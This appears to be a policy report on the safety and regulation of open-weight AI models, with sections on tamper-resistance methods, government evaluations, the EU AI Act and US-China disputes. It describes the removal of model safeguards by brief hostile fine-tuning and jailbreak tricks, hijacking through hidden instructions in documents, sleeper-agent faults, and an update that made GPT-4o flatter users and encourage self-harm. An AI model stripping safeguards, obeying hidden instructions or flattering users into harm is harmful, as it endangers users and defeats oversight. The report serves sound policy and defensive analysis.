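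Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. For example, removing toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it. Filtering is also hard to use against hacking, because fixing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Removing that knowledge would probably make a model worse at programming. Filtering is therefore most promising against biological weapons and least promising against hacking, though the evidence that open models are dangerous is thin for biological weapons and much stronger for hacking.

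### Training a model to resist modification

After training a model, a developer can try to suppress its dangerous knowledge. One method, circuit breaking, trains small add-ons to the weights. On forbidden subjects, these add-ons push the model's activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, and on everything else they leave the activations unchanged.

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using a forbidden passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But this protection soon wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, while filtered models kept theirs. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. When the researchers combined hostile fine-tuning with such a passage in the prompt, every defence failed,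 including filtering and circuit breaking together.

Another method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. Its inventors presented it as resistant to tampering. Two other groups later found that it gave weak protection against fine-tuning attacks and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Outside testers have repeatedly broken defences against hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred steps. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since one step usually covers many examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps of fine-tuning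 is very little work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives the figure of several hundred steps, but takes it from earlier research.

Results are also hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis and offers a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack. Better tests would identify the strongest defence but might not show whether it is strong enough. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

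### Testing the worst case

If modification is this easy, a developer learns little by testing only the model it plans to publish. In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes its model for misuse before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compares the result with existing open and closed models.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step before release. It says developers should consider a range of possible derivatives, including merged, compressed and distilled versions. Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

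Passing the test is only weak reassurance. It shows what one team managed with the methods available at the time, and someone with better data or a later technique may achieve more. Trying every combination of data, settings and attacks would cost too much. The developer also has a reason not to try too hard, since a frightening result could stop the release.

A good result does not show that the safeguards work, either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that gpt-oss used some of the new protective techniques and that adversarially fine-tuned versions of it stayed below OpenAI's "High" level. But if filtering made no difference to gpt-oss, those versions may have stayed below that level because the model wasn't capable enough.

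### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can offer a model to selected testers or through an API before it publishes the weights, while it can still correct mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version, which it could not have done with its open-weight gpt-oss models because users would still have had copies of the weights.

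Researchers have looked for options between open and closed release. A developer could keep a few of the model's layers on its own server and let users run the rest. This slows the model down, because every new token requires messages back and forth between the user's computer and the server. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another proposal is to release the model in encrypted form, but existing software can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the leading open models are thousands of times larger.

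A staged release, in which a developer launches a model before publishing its weights, helps defenders prepare, but it makes the release itself safer only if the developer is willing to change its plans. During the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 had completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Moonshot still published the weights on the date it had announced.

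The strictest measure is to set a level of danger in advance and keep any model that reaches it closed. Under a policy Meta published in February 2025, the company would keep a model that reached "high" risk internal until it had reduced the risk.

Such a rule is harder to apply in the middle tier, because the harm a release adds depends on what other developers have already published. GLM-5.3 is on thousands of computers, so withholding a model slightly weaker at hacking would protect almost nobody. The rule matters most for the developer with the best open-weight model in a dangerous subject, because releasing that model changes what attackers can get. That developer often also has the most to gain from publishing.

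After release, developers and researchers can try to trace where a model has gone. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, but fine-tuning, merging and quantization can erase it. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but charting all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The method also does not work on a product like Cursor's Composer, whose weights are private.

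### What developers publish

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the 2025 model that was most downloaded, as of October 2025, from each of ten developers. The table gives their results for OpenAI and the mid-sized developers covered here. Its last column shows which of these developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by companies and governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

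| Developer and model | Keeping harmful material out of training | Tests after hostile fine-tuning | Signed at Seoul or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | one to three sentences | no mention | no |
| DeepSeek, R1 | no mention | no mention | no |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | no mention | no mention | yes |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Nano | a paragraph | no mention | yes |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | a section | no mention | yes |
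| OpenAI, gpt-oss | a paragraph | a separate paper | yes |

None of the ten reports mentions staged release, ways to trace the model, or training against tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, and the comparison leaves out ordinary training to refuse requests, which is much more common. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia also publish separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. These help companies that want a safe product, but they don't stop an attacker, who can run the main model without them.

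A newer review found little improvement. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, examined 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the testing standards they checked, and most met none. Casper worked on this review as well as *Deep Ignorance*, so the studies are not entirely independent, but anyone can easily check whether a test has been published.

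The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and Meta signed, but Moonshot and Tencent did not. Cohere, Nvidia, Amazon and Meta later published frameworks.

A developer's signature is weak evidence that it tests its models. Z.ai signed, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

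The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. The index gives credit for published policies, so a company that works carefully but discloses little will score badly.

Tencent promised a safety report with the weights of Hy4. *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for the early version, openly describes non-safety faults, such as reasoning for too long and checking its own work too often. Tencent explains there, "We would rather ship early and hear what breaks". This is a sensible way to improve a slow model, because the next version can fix the problem, but it is a poor way to discover that a model helps people make weapons, because they can keep using the weights already released.

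Ai2 is unusual because outsiders can search Olmo's training data for dangerous material themselves, instead of relying on a sentence in a technical report.

### The US government's evaluations

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested several leading Chinese models. The table summarises four of its evaluations, the last of which it conducted jointly with AISI.

| Model | Published | Capability | Safeguards |
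|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software work | political censorship only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | no results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | mixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models | did not refuse hacking tasks |

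CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects, which it chose before seeing any results, and ran the model on its own servers. It combined the scores much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On this scale, which works like chess ratings, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

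On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only two months older. The difference came mainly from unfamiliar tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on public maths problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This is further evidence that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models.

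In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

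All these tests used GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. CAISI acknowledges that people can remove these refusals, so its results show the least that a criminal could get out of the model. Worst-case testing would be more informative for a model that anyone can modify.

The evaluations have also served a political purpose. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests, but its findings are more balanced than the announcement. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, and praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

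A more serious problem is that CAISI mostly compares open Chinese models with closed American ones. When GLM-5.2 answers more biology questions than Claude Opus 4.8, the reason could be that Z.ai is Chinese, that it is smaller than Anthropic, or that Claude has additional filters on Anthropic's servers. An article in Just Security concludes that no Chinese model would come close to passing a proper safety standard. CAISI would need to run the same tests on American open-weight models such as Beam and Ergo to find out whether nationality is the reason.

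CAISI also measures political censorship, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Such censorship matters to a newspaper or a school, but has little to do with whether a criminal can misuse the model.

Timing limits what these evaluations can achieve. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights were released, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after. Only the K3 assessment came before release.

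### Why smaller developers test less

Computing can be a small part of the cost. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. But a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a training run, and repeating the run could cost millions. Testing also requires specialists. A start-up that makes a programming model may have no one who can judge whether an answer about biological viruses is dangerous, so it would have to find such people before every major release.

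Competition makes safety work harder to justify. Customers compare models by ability and price, and the usual leaderboards don't measure resistance to tampering. Newer open models overtook Kimi K3 within a few months, so a developer that spent six weeks on safety tests would lose a good part of its time at the top. It would also bear the whole burden of work that mostly benefits the public. Casper and colleagues accept that companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards, particularly since any safeguard will eventually fail against enough fine-tuning.

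Publishing bad results can also hurt a developer more than publishing none. Some large developers of open-weight models use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage outsiders from testing their safeguards. Governments could change these incentives by requiring tests.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who publish weights should accept safety work as part of being open, though it describes the available safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding. A small developer can reasonably answer that its model adds almost no risk. Trillion Labs' Gravity-30B-A5B, for example, is far weaker than models anyone could already download, so a full set of worst-case tests would be a poor use of the company's money.

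The same answer is much less convincing from Z.ai or Moonshot. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it could not point to an open model that attackers already had and that was equally good at hacking.

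## How do laws and governments treat open models and smaller developers?

European law gives developers lighter duties if they publish weights, unless their model took a great deal of computing to train. American state laws apply only to models trained with even more computing, which leaves out nearly every mid-sized developer. In the summer of 2026 the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, then backed away. China's government promotes open models. A restriction imposed after release can influence which models companies use, but it does little to stop people who already have the weights from using them.

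### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, including models that foreign developers offer in the EU. A developer normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

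Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. The other two still apply, and they can be uncomfortable for a developer that keeps its data secret partly to avoid lawsuits.

To get the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that set limits based on the number of users or require separate commercial agreements. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences therefore qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 and Amazon's for Ergo probably don't, because they require large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

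The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

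Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning, such as DeepSeek's work on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, uses far less.

Cursor's Composer 2 is probably an exception, because its further training seems to have taken about three times as much computing as the base model, Kimi K2.5. With Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, the total in FLOP is:

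5.8 × 10²⁴ × (1 + 3) = 2.3 × 10²⁵

Cursor would therefore count as the developer of a new model, and that model would probably be presumed to pose systemic risk, although K2.5 itself was below the threshold for that presumption.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. All these duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the model's weights.

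New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

Congress may replace all three. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal from June for a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models. Developers that build the most powerful models and have over $500 million in revenue would have to hire independent auditors every six months, and could pay up to $1 million per day for each violation. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

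The bill had not passed by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version is more likely to pass now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January.

### Three developers against the lines

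The table applies the compute thresholds to three mid-sized developers, using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token.

| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10²⁵ | EU open-source exemption | California line, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ before reinforcement learning | close | yes, if below the line | below |
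| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | above | no | below |
| Amazon, Ergo | 3.3 × 10¹¹ per token | above, if Amazon used over 30 trillion tokens | no | above, if Amazon used over 300 trillion tokens |

The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro assumes that Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as K2.5. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters and K2.5 has 32 billion, so it would have taken 3.25 times as much computing to train. Moonshot probably used more tokens for K3.1 Pro, but it would have needed about five times as many to reach California's computing threshold.

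It can be hard to tell whether a model is over a compute threshold, as Reflection's Beam shows. The EU also counts reinforcement learning, for which Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip averaged more than 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a quarter of the maximum for Nvidia's older H100, the total passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Reflection would then have to test Beam for systemic risk, even though it is well behind the frontier, or persuade the Commission to exempt it.

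California's law has the opposite problem. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that has caused the most concern about hacking. If it has about 40 billion active parameters, like its predecessor, Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Z.ai's annualised revenue of $1.6 billion is above the law's $500 million threshold, but revenue matters only for developers that have crossed the compute threshold.

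Compute thresholds are still useful because a small developer like Trillion Labs can tell before training that the rules for dangerous models won't apply to it, and avoid the cost of complying. The thresholds work badly for the leaders of the middle tier because these developers get more capability out of each unit of computing than the frontier developers did a year or two earlier. The Commission could correct this in Europe if it is willing to use its power to designate smaller models.

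### The American dispute over Chinese models

The US government was already divided over Chinese open models in 2025. That summer, the Commerce Department drafted rules to protect domestic supply chains from these models, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios. The White House's AI Action Plan that year praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

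Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 strengthened the case for restrictions. On 22 July, the day the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Officials considered several measures:

- sanctions on Chinese developers, or adding them to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist;
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them;
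- security requirements and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models;
- official security warnings, and limits on which models federal agencies may use.

On 24 July, Nvidia and other companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft has published in full. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter asks for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and no "premature restrictions". It also distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, which it says narrower legal measures should address.

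The list of signatories grew from about two dozen to more than 200. It includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, and many developers with open models, such as Reflection, Mistral, Cohere and Poolside. Anthropic did not sign.

The White House at first seemed to prefer bans on particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It then set bans aside for the time being. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which an outcry from technology companies persuaded officials to focus on making American models more competitive.

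The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that a new testing programme would exclude open-weight models. President Trump had ordered the programme in June so that developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review. The exemption matters less than it seems, because government testers can download an open-weight model without asking, though usually only after its public release.

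The Open-Source AI Leadership Act followed on 27 August. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Colorado Republican who introduced it, says it would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models, publish assessments of the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", and compare the two groups' cost, performance and adoption. The bill would not ban anything. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but by early December there was no sign that the full committee had voted on it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

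In November, a report by Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies, and the chairmen want to extend that restriction to other Chinese developers.

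The Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that it uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Reuters' sources could not say whether the idea was gaining support, and it was still a proposal in early December.

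### Positions and interests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. He has also suggested that Chinese models violate US rules. The safety argument is serious because Anthropic can withdraw or restrict Claude, while Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3. Anthropic also sells only closed models and loses customers to cheaper Chinese ones. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic declined to comment.

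OpenAI's position is less clear, because it also signed the letter against premature restrictions. It told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework, not a reason to oppose openness. OpenAI could hold this view and consistently support American open models while opposing Chinese ones. That would also suit the company, which sells closed models and publishes weaker open ones.

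Nvidia's Jensen Huang became the public face of the opposition. He wrote his first post on X to defend open models, and his company started an alliance for open security tools that grew to more than 230 members. Open models, including Chinese ones, help Nvidia sell chips and give Microsoft, Google and Amazon more models to host. Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models. Executives at Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google reportedly feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would use national security to secure their own market position.

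Some members of Congress want stricter controls on chip exports, which would affect the Chinese developers behind most of the leading open models.

Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that, within the administration, Bessent and Kratsios favour a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is more willing to keep Chinese models available. Lutnick's position is a little surprising, since he called reliance on foreign AI dangerous in 2025. Rogin and Frankel point out that Bessent also has to consider the stock market, because AI-related shares produced roughly 80% of its gains in 2025 and cheap Chinese competition could hurt them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports American open models and opposes a regulatory regime, which he says would be obsolete within 48 hours.

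Members of Congress who share the same worry about China disagree about how to respond. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, calls a ban wrong and wants a federal agency to test all models, wherever they come from. Garbarino and Moolenaar want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems. Another House bill, introduced in April, targets foreign adversaries that extract the abilities of closed American models (U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026)).

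Much of the dispute confuses the risks of Chinese models with the risks of open ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the trouble with Chinese open models is "that they're Chinese", not that they are open. He worries about propaganda and about "sleeper agents", hidden faults that somebody could trigger later. Those are good reasons to keep a model away from a power station, even if its developer offers it only through an API. They have little to do with ransomware gangs, which could use an equally capable American model instead. Garbarino and Moolenaar's proposal addresses the risks of Chinese models, and Khanna's addresses misuse by criminals.

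### China's support for open models

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and share their work. He compared AI development to a symphony that no country should perform alone. China's 2017 AI plan had already promoted open-source platforms, and its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 made widespread adoption the central aim.

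In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) explains China's practical reasons for favoring open models. China started late, has limited access to advanced chips, and wants to depend less on foreign software. Open models let its companies build on one another's work and let many more businesses use AI. Luong does not settle whether China would have chosen this approach if it had plenty of chips.

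China supports its AI industry, including open models, with public money. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, though their data centres ran at 20 to 30% of capacity. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have funded open-source AI, and the state subsidises customers' use of models. In Epoch AI's data, the number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

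The paper's title refers to two feedback loops. In the first, people adapt open models, and developers learn from the results. ByteDance, for example, built a popular video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's models. In the second, factories and robots use small models and produce data that can improve the next ones. Luong argues that US export controls do little about the second loop, because small models need much less computing power.

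The evidence for the first loop is stronger than the evidence for the second. A factory that runs Qwen on its own machines does not have to send its data to Alibaba, so the second loop works only if companies share their data. They often don't, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has called China's good data "fragmented and scattered". Luong's main factory example saves about $140,000 a year, a modest return for a national strategy. American and European manufacturers can also download the same models.

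China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in China, forbid content that threatens state power and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. The rules do not stop a developer from publishing weights. But if a developer trains one model for both its Chinese service and open release, the published weights will be censored too, as American tests of Kimi found. The government's support for open models may also depend on China being behind, since a country with the best models would have more to lose by giving them away.

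*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls Evans's bill a double standard because it promotes American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The bill does both, although China also supports open source partly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

### Can a restriction work once people have the weights?

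As a defence against misuse, a US ban on open-weight models would achieve very little. It could not remove copies of GLM-5.3 from computers in other countries, and another law about which model to use will not deter criminals who already break the law to hack hospitals. A ban would also take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to an attack in July because the commercial models' safeguards hindered its work.

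A ban could do more to change which models American businesses use. Few companies can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most would have to stop using it if American hosts were barred from offering it. Many could still run small models like Qwen4-35B-A3B on a single computer without regulators noticing.

Sanctions would also affect Moonshot more than DeepSeek. They could make it illegal for large American hosts to sign the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires, but hosts need no agreement to sell access to DeepSeek's models. Putting a company on the Entity List alone would have less effect, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may sell to the company. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, and Americans still use its models.

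Any rule based on nationality has to define what counts as a Chinese model, including whether Composer 2 does and whether an American model trained on Kimi's answers does, even though it contains none of Moonshot's weights. A disclosure rule would have the same difficulty, and it would mostly affect companies that are honest about what they use.

Procurement rules avoid some of these problems because the government doesn't need to control every copy of a model. It can refuse to buy products that contain certain models, require contractors to disclose what they use, and cancel the contract if they lie. Such rules can help with concerns about hidden faults or foreign influence in sensitive systems, but they don't stop criminals from using the models. Their effect could also spread beyond the government, because a contractor may prefer to use one model for all its customers.

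Governments can also control the use of open models through the companies that host them. In the Decoder's summary of Axios's reporting, OpenAI strategist Dean W. Ball predicts that the government will create just enough legal risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. He warns that too much risk would drive start-ups to less reputable hosts. Liability would be more useful for safety if it depended on what hosts do about misuse, regardless of which country a model comes from. If hosts had been required to look for attacks, they might have noticed the simulated ones that researchers ran with GLM-5.3, but such a rule would not apply to people who run the model themselves.

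Public money can make American open models more attractive without banning anything. The letter's signatories want the government to pay for computing and shared datasets. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developing safer open-weight models should be a national priority. Safer American models could help businesses that want a dependable model. They would do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available, and GLM-5.3 will remain available however good the American models become.

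Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead of a subsidy. Leading developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators had approved them. Businesses would then have a reason to expect new versions, which one-off American releases have not given them. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. The range between those two limits is narrow, and it may disappear in areas such as hacking, where the best Chinese models are already dangerous.

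Governments have the most influence before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot and Z.ai earn money abroad, so the EU or the United States could make pre-release testing a condition of doing business there. The EU already does this for models above its compute threshold, but it has less power over a developer that gives up European sales. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would achieve little once the weights are public.
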